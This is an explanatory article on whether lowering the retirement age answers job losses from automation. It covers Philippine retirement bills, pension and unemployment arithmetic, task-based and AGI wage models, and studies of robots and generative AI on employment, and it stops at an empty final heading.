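# Automation, job loss and a lower retirement age

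## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Politicians and trade unionists have proposed several remedies for a shortage of jobs, including a lower retirement age, which some of them now propose as an answer to automation. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Economists call it displacement when workers lose tasks or whole jobs this way.

The argument for a lower retirement age is roughly that an employer who can buy a machine for a task needs fewer hours of human labour to produce the same goods, so somebody has to work less. A worker of 30 who loses a job can retrain or move to another city, and has decades to earn back the cost. A worker of 61 has a few years at best, and employers know it. The proposal would therefore let older workers retire on a pension and leave the remaining jobs to people who still need a career. Total hours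 would fall by the same amount either way, but older workers would retire instead of younger workers becoming unemployed.

A lower retirement age would cover two groups of older people, and a policy can help one while doing nothing for the other. A 61-year-old who has already lost a job to automation needs an income, but retiring opens no vacancy because the job no longer exists. Someone the same age who is still employed can open a vacancy by retiring, but does not need help.

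In *Let's retire at 55*, the Dallas trade unionist Gene Lantz argues from the driverless cars and trucks on Texas roads that no driver's job is safe. He thinks fighting the machines is hopeless and wants workers to demand shorter hours or fewer working years. He proposes a public pension at 55, perhaps even 50, with adequate monthly payments and health care. He would pay for it by taxing the profits of technology firms, four of which, he notes, plan to spend $700 billion or more on AI in a single year. Earlier retirement is meant to leave enough jobs for everyone, but Lantz does not estimate how many people would retire or how many jobs they would free. Some older workers may leave early whatever the law is. *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, predicts that AI will raise exits from work among computer programmers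 by over 25 percent.

### A Philippine bill to create vacancies

The part of the argument about vacancies is much older than the current worry about AI, and it does not depend on automation. A recent example is House Bill 6954 in the Philippines, which Representative Nelson Legacion filed on 17 December 2025. According to BusinessWorld's *Lower retirement age proposed to boost workforce openings* (2025), the bill would cut the mandatory retirement age from 65 to 60 for public and private sector workers. Government employees with at least 15 years of service could choose to retire at 55.

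In his explanatory note, Legacion promises "a substantial number of vacancies" for younger job seekers. Rising unemployment in the Philippines helps to explain the appeal. The rate had reached 5% in October 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and about 2.54 million people were looking for work. Legacion also wants people to retire while they are fit enough to enjoy it. He concedes that a lower age could make the pension funds run out sooner, since members would pay in for fewer years and collect benefits for more, and his bill would require the two state funds to study the effect.

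In his case for House Bill 6954, Legacion expects younger staff to help agencies and companies adopt new technology. He does not argue that technology has left too little work for everyone, so the bill is not an automation measure.

No committee or floor vote on House Bill 6954 had been reported by early December 2026. A narrower proposal, limited to government staff, has advanced. In May 2026 a House committee approved House Bill 207, which would let them retire at 56 instead of 60 without changing the compulsory age, according to SunStar's *Panel approves bill lowering optional retirement age to 56 from 60* (2026). By November, House Bill 10995, which would make the same change, had passed its second reading. Its sponsor, Jose Manuel Alba, stressed that nobody would have to retire at 56, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *Panukala para ibaba sa 56 yrs old ang optional retirement age* (2026).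 Alba's main reasons were health and family duties, and he mentioned jobs for younger Filipinos only as a possible result. Antonio Tinio, who co-authored House Bill 207, likewise focused on teachers who keep working through illness.

The House passed the optional-age measure on 24 November by 209 votes to none, with one abstention. The vote count comes from *菲律宾政府将把公务员退休年龄从60岁降至56岁* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), published by the Chinese-language service of the Russian agency Sputnik. The bill still needs to pass the Senate, where, Tinio complained, similar bills from several earlier Congresses had stalled. The Sputnik headline omits the word "optional", which Soberano (2026) keeps in *Panukalang batas na ibaba sa 56-anyos ang optional retirement age*, so it reads as though retirement at 56 will be compulsory.

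### Three ages at which people retire

"The retirement age" can mean at least three things.

The normal retirement age is the age at which a person can draw a full public pension without reduction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures it for someone who has worked without a break since age 22, and uses the highest age where a country has several pension schemes. By that measure, OECD's *Current retirement ages* puts the 2024 average at 64.7 years for men and 63.9 for women. Türkiye had by far the lowest ages, at 52 and 49, while Denmark, Iceland and Norway had the highest, at 67. OECD's *Future retirement ages* puts the average at 66.4 for people who entered the labour market in 2024, so a government that lowered the age now would be going against the trend.

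The earliest retirement age is the youngest age at which a person can claim a public pension, usually at a reduced rate. It is commonly two to five years below the normal age. In 2024, an American could claim at 62 but had to wait until 66.7 for the full amount; in Germany the two ages were 63 and 66.2. Some countries have no early option; in Britain, nobody could claim the state pension before 66.

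In employment law, a mandatory retirement age is the age at which an employer may end a job on grounds of age, whether or not the worker agrees. Murcia reported in *Supreme Court Rules Early Retirement at 60 Requires Employee Consent* (2026) that the Philippine Supreme Court found a company had illegally dismissed a worker by terminating them at 60, because nobody has to retire before 65 without consenting to it. If House Bill 6954, with its mandatory age of 60, had been law, the company would presumably have needed no consent.

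Lowering each of these ages has a different effect. A lower normal age usually means a larger pension for anyone who retires before the old one, including people who would have retired then anyway. A lower earliest age lets people retire sooner on a smaller pension and does not affect anyone else. It matters most to people who have lost their jobs and have no savings. A lower mandatory age takes away the right to keep working in a job past that age. It is the surest way to vacate jobs, provided that employers enforce it, but it does nothing for workers whom machines have already displaced.

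National rules can blur these distinctions. Poland cut its retirement age by 14 months in October 2017, to 65 for men and 60 for women. But a Polish pension depends on a worker's lifetime contributions and on life expectancy at retirement, so each year of earlier retirement lowers it by around 6%, according to the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2017* (2017). The cut therefore worked much like a lower earliest retirement age, letting people retire sooner on a smaller pension. Polish employers are not allowed to set a mandatory retirement age.

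### What a pension costs when it starts early

The Polish rule is one form of actuarial reduction, a cut in the yearly pension that offsets the cost of paying it for more years. Suppose that a full pension is 1,000 a month from 65, and that a worker expects to live to 85. She would collect 240,000 over twenty years. If she claimed at 60 and still got 1,000 a month, she would collect 300,000. To keep the total at 240,000, the fund has to pay her 800 a month, which is 20% less, or four percentage points for each year she goes early. (This leaves out interest and the contributions she stops making, both of which would call for a deeper cut.)

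Actual reductions are similar, averaging 4.4% across the OECD for retiring one year early and ranging from 2.9% in Switzerland to 7.2% in Canada. Over five years, the average rate would bring her pension down to 780 a month, and the Canadian rate to 640. OECD's *Recent pension reforms* describes the average as close to actuarial neutrality, the point at which early retirement neither costs nor saves the fund money over a person's lifetime. Belgium and Luxembourg apply no reduction. A promise to let people retire at 60 can therefore be cheap or expensive to keep, depending on the size of the reduction, which campaigners seldom mention.

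Another option for the same worker is a bridge benefit, a payment that supports an older person without work until the pension starts. If the state paid her 700 a month from 60 to 65, the bridge would cost 42,000, and at 65 she would move on to her full pension of 1,000 a month. Compared with the early pension of 800, she would receive 100 a month less until 65 and 200 a month more for the rest of her life. The state can also restrict a bridge to people who have lost their jobs, which is hard to do with a general pension age.

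A reform can be neutral over a lifetime and still cause a shortfall in this year's budget, because most public pensions are at least partly pay-as-you-go, meaning that current workers' contributions finance current pensions. If 300 workers support 100 pensioners on 1,000 a month each, every worker pays about 333. If 20 of those workers then retire at 60 on the reduced pension of 800, the monthly bill rises to 116,000 and the remaining 280 workers each pay about 414. Even if younger people who had no work before take over all 20 jobs, each worker pays about 387. The actuarial reduction repays the fund only years later, when those 20 people are drawing 800 and would otherwise have been drawing 1,000.

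### Why unemployment can fall along with employment

Supporters of earlier retirement tend to judge it by the unemployment rate, which can be misleading. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. The rate is the unemployed share of the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed. Someone who retires and stops looking for work is in neither group.

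With 2.54 million people unemployed and an unemployment rate of 5%, the Philippine labour force is about 50.8 million. If 500,000 older employees retired, and employers gave 200,000 of their jobs to unemployed younger people and left the other 300,000 unfilled, unemployment would fall to 2.34 million in a labour force of 50.3 million. A minister could call the resulting drop in the rate, from 5% to about 4.7%, a success even though 300,000 fewer people would be working.

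The result does not depend on those particular numbers. Let *U* be the number of unemployed, *L* the labour force, *R* the number of employees who retire, and *r* the refill rate, which is the number of other workers who gain a job for each older worker who leaves one. If everyone who gets a job was unemployed before, the new unemployment rate is (*U* − *rR*) / (*L* − *R*). This is lower than the old unemployment rate, *U*/*L*, whenever *r* is greater than *U*/*L*. At 5% unemployment, the rate therefore falls if more than one in twenty of the vacated jobs is refilled. Employment falls unless *r* reaches one. The unemployment rate and employment therefore both fall at any refill rate between one in twenty and one, which is nearly the whole range of possible outcomes.

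Lowering the retirement age reduces the unemployment rate even more easily when the retirees were already unemployed, because nobody has to be hired for the rate to fall. This creates no jobs, though it may be a kindness to people who had no real prospect of work.

### The lump of labour

Economists often object that such proposals rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs to share out. In the terms used above, the fallacy assumes that the refill rate is always one. The phrase goes back to arguments over whether a shorter working day would reduce unemployment, and economists have since used it to answer fears about immigrants, working women and machines. They reason that additional workers spend their income on goods and services, which other people have to produce. The share of American workers employed in food production fell from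 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, but this did not leave mass unemployment, because other industries grew. Similarly, an older worker who stays on need not keep a younger one out, since the older worker's wages help to pay for other people's jobs. This argument applies to whole economies over a number of years. A school with money for forty teachers may still be unable to hire a new one this term until another leaves. Not everyone who favours sharing out work assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, either. Keynes, for example, thought that shorter hours could relieve unemployment.

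### The questions on which the proposal depends

The case for a lower retirement age as an answer to automation is a chain, and a weak link anywhere changes what the policy would do:

1. Does automation shrink the total amount of work, or does it mostly move work from some jobs to others?
2. What have robots, computers and AI done to employment so far?
3. Do older and less mobile workers really find it harder to get another job, and if so, why?
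4. Who stops working when the age falls: people whom machines have displaced, or people with secure jobs and good pensions?
5. How many of the vacated jobs do younger workers get?
6. Do firms that lose older staff hire replacements, or do they buy more machines?
7. What does the public budget lose, once missing taxes and contributions count alongside the extra pensions?
8. Do prices rise when fewer people produce and just as many consume?
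9. Are the retirees themselves better off, in income and in health?
10. Could a narrower scheme, such as a bridge benefit for displaced workers, do the same good for less money?

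## How automation removes and creates work

Whether automation reduces the total amount of work depends partly on what one counts. People who fear that machines will take a disproportionate share of jobs may mean that machines do a growing share of tasks, that owners of capital take a growing share of income, or that one group of workers bears most of the losses.

Each of these can happen without the others. Machines took over most American farm work, for example, without leaving mass unemployment. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, can fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) puts the American labour share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019, and average pay grew over those years. Losses can also fall on one group while the economy booms. In the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios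 for Transformative AI*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have.

The right remedy depends on how automation affects workers. If machines take over more tasks but everyone finds other work at decent pay, no remedy is needed. If income shifts from workers to owners of capital, a tax on profits or wider share ownership addresses the problem more directly than lowering the retirement age. A lower retirement age makes most sense if the losses fall mainly on older workers.

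### The task model

Economists commonly analyse automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm assigns each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

Suppose a clerk checks invoices and new software can check them for less. The firm gives the task to the software and, if its output stays the same, needs less labour, which is the displacement effect. The firm's costs also fall, so it can cut prices or keep the profit, leaving its customers or its owners with more to spend. Some of that money goes on tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. Technology may also create tasks that nobody did before, such as auditing the software. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and show that new tasks for people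 always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. Automation on its own lowers the labour share and can raise or lower the demand for labour.

The simplest version needs only arithmetic. Divide all production into 100 tasks, and suppose that buyers spend the same amount on each, whatever it costs. If people do 60 of the tasks, workers receive 60% of all income, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. The average wage then follows from the definition of the labour share:

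wage = labour share × output per worker

If each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, the wage is $60,000. If machines then take over 10 more tasks, the labour share drops to 50%, and a worker has to produce $120,000 to earn the same wage. The wage therefore rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%. In general, output per worker has to grow by a factor of the old labour share divided by the new one, here 60/50, to keep the wage unchanged.

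New tasks lower that threshold. If five new human tasks replace five of the machine tasks, people do 55 of the 100 tasks, and the threshold falls to 60/55, or growth of about 9%.

| Growth in output per worker | Wage if people do 50 tasks | Wage if people do 55 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5 | 57.75 |
| 10% | 55 | 60.5 |
| 20% | 60 | 66 |
| 30% | 65 | 71.5 |

How much output grows depends on how much better the machines are. If the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed, the assumption of equal spending implies that the logarithm of output rises by the fraction of tasks that move from people to machines, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of human to machine cost (averaged over the changeover). If machines did the ten tasks for 20% less than people do, output would rise by only about 2%, and the wage would fall by about 15%. To raise output by 20%, the machines would have to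 do the work for roughly a sixth of what people cost. Automation with machines just good enough to replace people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, is therefore worse for wages than automation with much better machines.

Equal spending is a convenient assumption but not always realistic. If the tasks that people keep are hard to do without, buyers will spend a growing part of their income on them as the machine tasks get cheaper, and the labour share will fall by less than the number of automated tasks would imply. If buyers can easily switch to what machines make, it will fall by more.

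### More capital per worker

Firms soon invest in more machines, so each worker has more equipment and produces more. This is why two recent models predict that automation will raise the average wage even as it reduces the share of income that goes to workers.

Autor and Kausik start from the same equation as the example above. They prove that, with competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling labour and capital doubles output), the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages. They estimate that the labour share is too high in all twelve rich countries they examined. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share would raise the average wage by about 2.4%.

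The theorem is sound, but there is some reason to doubt the estimate. It compares different labour shares while holding general productivity fixed, and in Autor and Kausik's production function this makes the result depend on the unit used to measure capital. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars per hour of work instead of dollars can turn the wage gain into a loss. Autor and Kausik also point out that their result holds only if technology or investment causes the labour share to fall. If it falls because firms use market power to pay less, wages fall with no offsetting gain.

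*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI and ageing together, treating AI as a separate kind of capital alongside buildings and ordinary equipment. The model's results for wages depend almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, firms use about 2% more AI per worker.

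The labour share falls if the elasticity is above 1, but the wage falls only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital. Yango sets α at 0.33, so the wage threshold is about 3. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% increase in AI capital raises output per worker by 1.38% and cuts the labour share by 1.03%, so the wage rises by 0.35%. As in the example with 100 tasks, the wage rises because the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

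Yango regards an elasticity above 3 as implausible, because published estimates mostly lie between 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates are for capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Software that can do most of what an office worker does is a much closer substitute for a worker than a lathe, which needs an operator. If AI and workers were perfect substitutes, more AI would lower the wage in this model too.

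Yango finds that longer lives also raise wages, because people who expect a long retirement save more and their savings pay for more capital. The model is of little use for studying a lower retirement age, since everyone works for one period and is retired in the next. In the model, retirees gain first when AI improves because they own a large part of the capital, and their higher consumption accounts for most of the rise in total consumption. A 61-year-old who has lost a job and has no savings would not share in that gain.

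### When jobs disappear as well

In the models so far, everyone who wants to work at the going wage has a job, so automation can lower that wage but can't cause unemployment. For unemployment to rise, something has to stop the wage from adjusting or stop people from reaching the jobs that exist.

The wage may be unable to fall. Suppose machines take the ten tasks and output per worker grows by 15%. The wage that keeps everyone employed is then 57.5, but a union contract or minimum wage holds it at 60. Employers will cut staff until the remaining workers are productive enough to justify a wage of 60. With people doing half the tasks and the number of machines fixed, that means cutting about 8% of jobs.

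Demand may grow too little to replace the jobs that automation removes. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 units a week, and automation cuts the labour needed for each unit by a fifth and the price by a tenth. The factory then needs 84 people if sales rise by only 5%, and 104 if they rise by 30%. When sales rise by only 5%, the money customers save will create jobs elsewhere, but possibly in another town and for people with other skills. In a recession, it may create no jobs for some time.

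Matching people to jobs also takes time. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which people have to search for vacancies but AI can fill them immediately. In the simulation, AI displaces people even when it costs the same, because it fills openings first. It adds up to 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when demand for products responds little to price, but almost nothing when demand responds strongly, because firms then create enough openings for both. If AI is much cheaper than people, layoffs cause most of the added unemployment. Most of the dismissed workers find another job, but until then they compete with AI and other applicants for vacancies.

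These effects are this large because the simulation assumes that AI faces no delay. Real firms can take months or years to fit software into their work. But the simulation does explain how people could lose jobs to a machine that is no cheaper than they are, which the simple task model cannot.

People may also choose to stop working. If the wage for a job falls by 15%, a 30-year-old with a family will probably accept the cut, but a 61-year-old with a paid-off house may retire. Employment then falls without any rise in unemployment. A pension that starts earlier lets more people make this choice.

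The case for earlier retirement depends on whether wages are rigid or demand is weak. If either is true, unemployed people are waiting for jobs, and a retiree can make room for one of them if the employer still needs the work done. If wages adjust freely, there is no such queue, and retirement would help younger workers mainly by making labour scarcer. In the example with people doing 50 of the 100 tasks, 5% fewer workers would raise the wage of the rest by about 2.6% and reduce total output by about 2.5%. The wage gain assumes that firms do not respond by buying more machines.

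### If machines could do everything

So far, automation has always left some tasks for people. Economists have begun to model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they usually define as AI that can do every task people do.

The usual argument that people would still have work is based on comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour a computer can draft 100 contracts or handle 20 customer calls, while a person can draft one contract or handle one call. The computer is better at both, but it could draft five contracts in the time it takes to handle one call, whereas a person could draft only one in the time they take to handle a call. It therefore makes sense to leave some calls to people as long as computing time is scarce.

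A worker with a comparative advantage over computers may still earn too little to live on. Suppose an hour of human work on the phone saves a twentieth of an hour of computing. If computing costs $1,000 an hour, the worker can earn up to $50 an hour. If it costs $10 an hour, the worker can earn at most 50 cents, even though the comparative advantage remains.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) builds a full model on this idea. (Restrepo also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.) Some work, such as producing energy and food, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless that work grows too. Other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, is supplementary. If AI did only some of the bottleneck work, the limited number of people doing the rest would hold back the economy, so it would eventually become profitable to use computers there too. People may keep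 some of the supplementary work. In either kind of work, nobody can earn more than it would cost for computers to do the same work.

As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, and cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 for all computers together, which is far more than a few billion brains could perform. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them in a world with artificial general intelligence.

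Society could afford early retirement in that scenario, but it would not help younger workers who compete with AI. The price of computing sets their wage, so their wage stays the same however many older colleagues leave.

Restrepo is nonetheless fairly optimistic about pay, arguing that total wages would be higher than in a world without AGI. A group of workers could always set up on their own, use none of the new technology, and produce what they produced before, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least that much. This holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the group also needs land or energy, it has to outbid data centre operators for them, and Restrepo concedes that the argument then fails.

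In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that materials such as rare earths could limit production whatever AI can do. They add that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already use a good deal of automation and could lose from more of it. Owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power that workers are no longer paid what their work is worth. However, the three authors doubt that AI can replace all human work. For example, people watch athletes because the athletes are human, so more computing can't replace them.

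*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) also focuses on scarce resources. If AGI can do any job, deploying more of it has the same effect as adding workers. Barnett writes output as *A L^a K^b*, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour including AGI, and *K* is capital. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, *aA L^(a−1) K^b*. Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, and that the remaining 0.1 is the share of land, which is in fixed supply. If labour grows tenfold and capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by 21%, because ten times as many workers and machines share the same land. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to offset that 21% fall.

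Barnett expects that technological progress may well keep wages up for many years, since AGI would speed up research. But technology cannot improve forever, and once it stops, only the scarcity of labour can support wages. If all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people would die and labour would become scarce again. AGI removes that floor because it needs only electricity. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even then, people could live well on dividends or state payments such as a public pension at 55, though contributions from wages could not finance that pension.

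Depending on how fast automation proceeds, wages could fall well before machines can do everything, or keep rising for a long time. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If automation is slow enough, investment keeps labour scarce and wages may rise forever. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, too many people compete for the remaining tasks.

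Restrepo's model describes two ways automation could proceed. If computing power is the bottleneck, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least of it, and workers have time to move to others. If computing power is plentiful but know-how is lacking, each breakthrough automates a task suddenly. Workers can still move to other tasks as long as their skills are useful there. When firms automate the last task that uses a skill, the wage for that skill drops at once to the cost of the computing that replaces it, and people who are too old to learn another skill have no other work to move to.

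## What robots, computers and AI have done to employment so far

The models in the last section allow for almost any outcome, so evidence from places that already use the machines matters. Economists know most about industrial robots because factories installed them early enough for researchers to follow towns and workers for two decades. They have less than four years of data on generative AI.

### Industrial robots in America and Germany

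An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can weld, paint or pack without a human operator. American firms quadrupled their use of robots between 1993 and 2007, to about one per thousand workers, according to MIT Sloan. The rate in Europe reached 1.6 per thousand.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the mix of industries in each US commuting zone, an area within which most people both live and work, to predict where robots would go. A zone with many car workers counts as highly exposed because car makers in general adopted robots, whatever the local plant did. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not simply compare towns that bought robots with towns that did not, because a factory with many orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would make the comparison misleading.

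Employment and wages fell behind in the exposed zones. *Robots and Jobs* (2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of people have jobs, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, so each added robot means a loss of roughly 3.3 jobs. Before 1990 the exposed zones had followed the same path as other zones, and imports from China and Mexico do not explain the gap.

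Even so, the whole American stock of robots in 2007 would have lowered the share of people in work by only about 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is indirect, because a comparison between zones can show only that exposed zones did worse than others. It misses any benefit that reaches all zones, such as cheaper cars. A national figure therefore requires a model, and the 2017 working paper gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

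*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of prediction to Germany and added official records that follow individual workers. *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, but that service firms in the same areas added as many, so total employment did not change.

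German factories cut these jobs by hiring fewer young people, as *Adjusting to Robots* also reports, not by dismissing workers. Workers in exposed plants were, if anything, more likely to stay with their employer, and many moved to another occupation in the same plant. In *German Robots*, an earlier draft by Dauth and colleagues, machine operators with medium skills kept their jobs but lost earnings, while managers gained.

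Robots therefore reduced the number of factory jobs in both countries, but their effect on total employment differed. Part of this difference may come from German dismissal law, which makes retraining a worker more attractive than firing one. Later work on Germany also finds that young workers lost a larger share of their earnings to automation than older workers did. In Turkey, by contrast, people who already worked in manufacturing bore more of the loss. They tended to leave both their workplace and their occupation, and seldom found a job outside manufacturing, while younger workers moved between industries.

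### Why firms that buy robots can grow while jobs disappear

Firms that install robots often hire more people afterwards, but their competitors may be shrinking, so this hiring does not show that robots increase employment overall.

Suppose a town has two plants that make the same part, and each employs 100 people to make 1,000 units a week. The first plant buys robots, which cut the labour per unit by 30%, and lowers its price. Its weekly orders rise to 1,600 units, for which it needs 112 people. Most of the extra orders come from the second plant, which is left with 500 units and needs only 50 people. The first plant now employs 12% more people, but the town has lost 38 of its 200 jobs.

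Economists have found that firms that adopted robots in France, Spain and the Netherlands grew at the expense of their rivals. A researcher who compared the two plants would mistake such a shift in jobs for evidence that robots are good for employment. Adopters also tend to be more productive to begin with, and some would have grown without robots. Studies of whole areas account for jobs lost at rivals, but only if the rivals are local. If the second plant were in another region, the town would gain 12 jobs and the losses would fall outside the area studied.

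### Computers

Computers changed the kinds of jobs people do more visibly than the number of jobs. Employment shifted from middle-paid occupations towards low-paid and high-paid ones, while total employment kept growing.

In the 1980s people who used a computer at work earned noticeably more than people who did not. Much of the difference came from employers giving computers to workers who were already better paid, so it was a poor measure of how much computers raised pay. Studies of chatbots face the same problem, since the people who take them up first are not a random sample.

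### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, reached a mass audience with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the research on its effects uses a score called AI exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A high score alone does not predict job loss, because a tool that makes workers faster can also bring in more customers.

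The best-known results come from data held by the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month and sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The August 2026 revision has data up to June. AI had not caused widespread job loss by then. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

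Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

The estimates by age below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The last column adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree.

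| Age | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Gap after adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the youngest group's figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted figure is only barely so. For workers over 50, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5, so a modest loss remains possible.

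The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay barely differed by exposure, but the payroll data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds the opposite in occupation-level data, with slower wage growth in exposed jobs and no loss of employment. The two results are hard to reconcile.

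The strongest sign that AI is contributing to the gap is that the gap varies with how people use AI. Researchers can estimate from conversations with Anthropic's Claude whether people in an occupation mostly hand tasks over to AI or mostly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 points less in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations where working alongside AI was more common.

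The 19% figure may not apply to the whole country. ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

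Official employment records contain a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed ones. Hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks of its launch.

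*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored college majors' exposure to AI by the jobs their graduates took before AI arrived, rather than the jobs they took afterwards. In the Census Bureau's September 2026 release, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates with the most exposed majors. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

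### Studies that find little or no effect

Other studies have not found this effect. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast, as they should be if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. Its joint study with Brookings found a broadly stable labour market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' summary, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

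This can be consistent with the payroll results. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed jobs. An 11% fall in those jobs removes about 6% of the age group's jobs, or roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. A fall that small could easily fail to show up in a measure of the whole labour market.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the vulnerable group directly, using the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They focused on June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching made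 the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant rise.

Unemployment can stay flat while graduates' prospects get worse, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years, so a decline that built up gradually over those years would stand out less. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in graduate employment this summer.

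The most detailed evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. It links their answers to monthly pay records up to December 2024 and compares how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after ChatGPT's launch. It finds no effect on earnings or hours, and rules out average effects larger than 2%. Daily users and workers who reported large time savings did not fare differently either.

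Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate the most that AI could have contributed to the fall. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and AI could have lowered the share of early-career workers at these workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point. Multiplying the two gives 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

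Chatbots changed the work people did. Of those who used them, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 points faster than other workers'.

However, the Danish comparison could miss the effect of employers' expectations about AI. An employer who expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring now, before encouraging anyone to use a chatbot. If adopters and non-adopters both froze hiring for that reason, the comparison would show no difference between them. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes as a possible cause of the overall decline.

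### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

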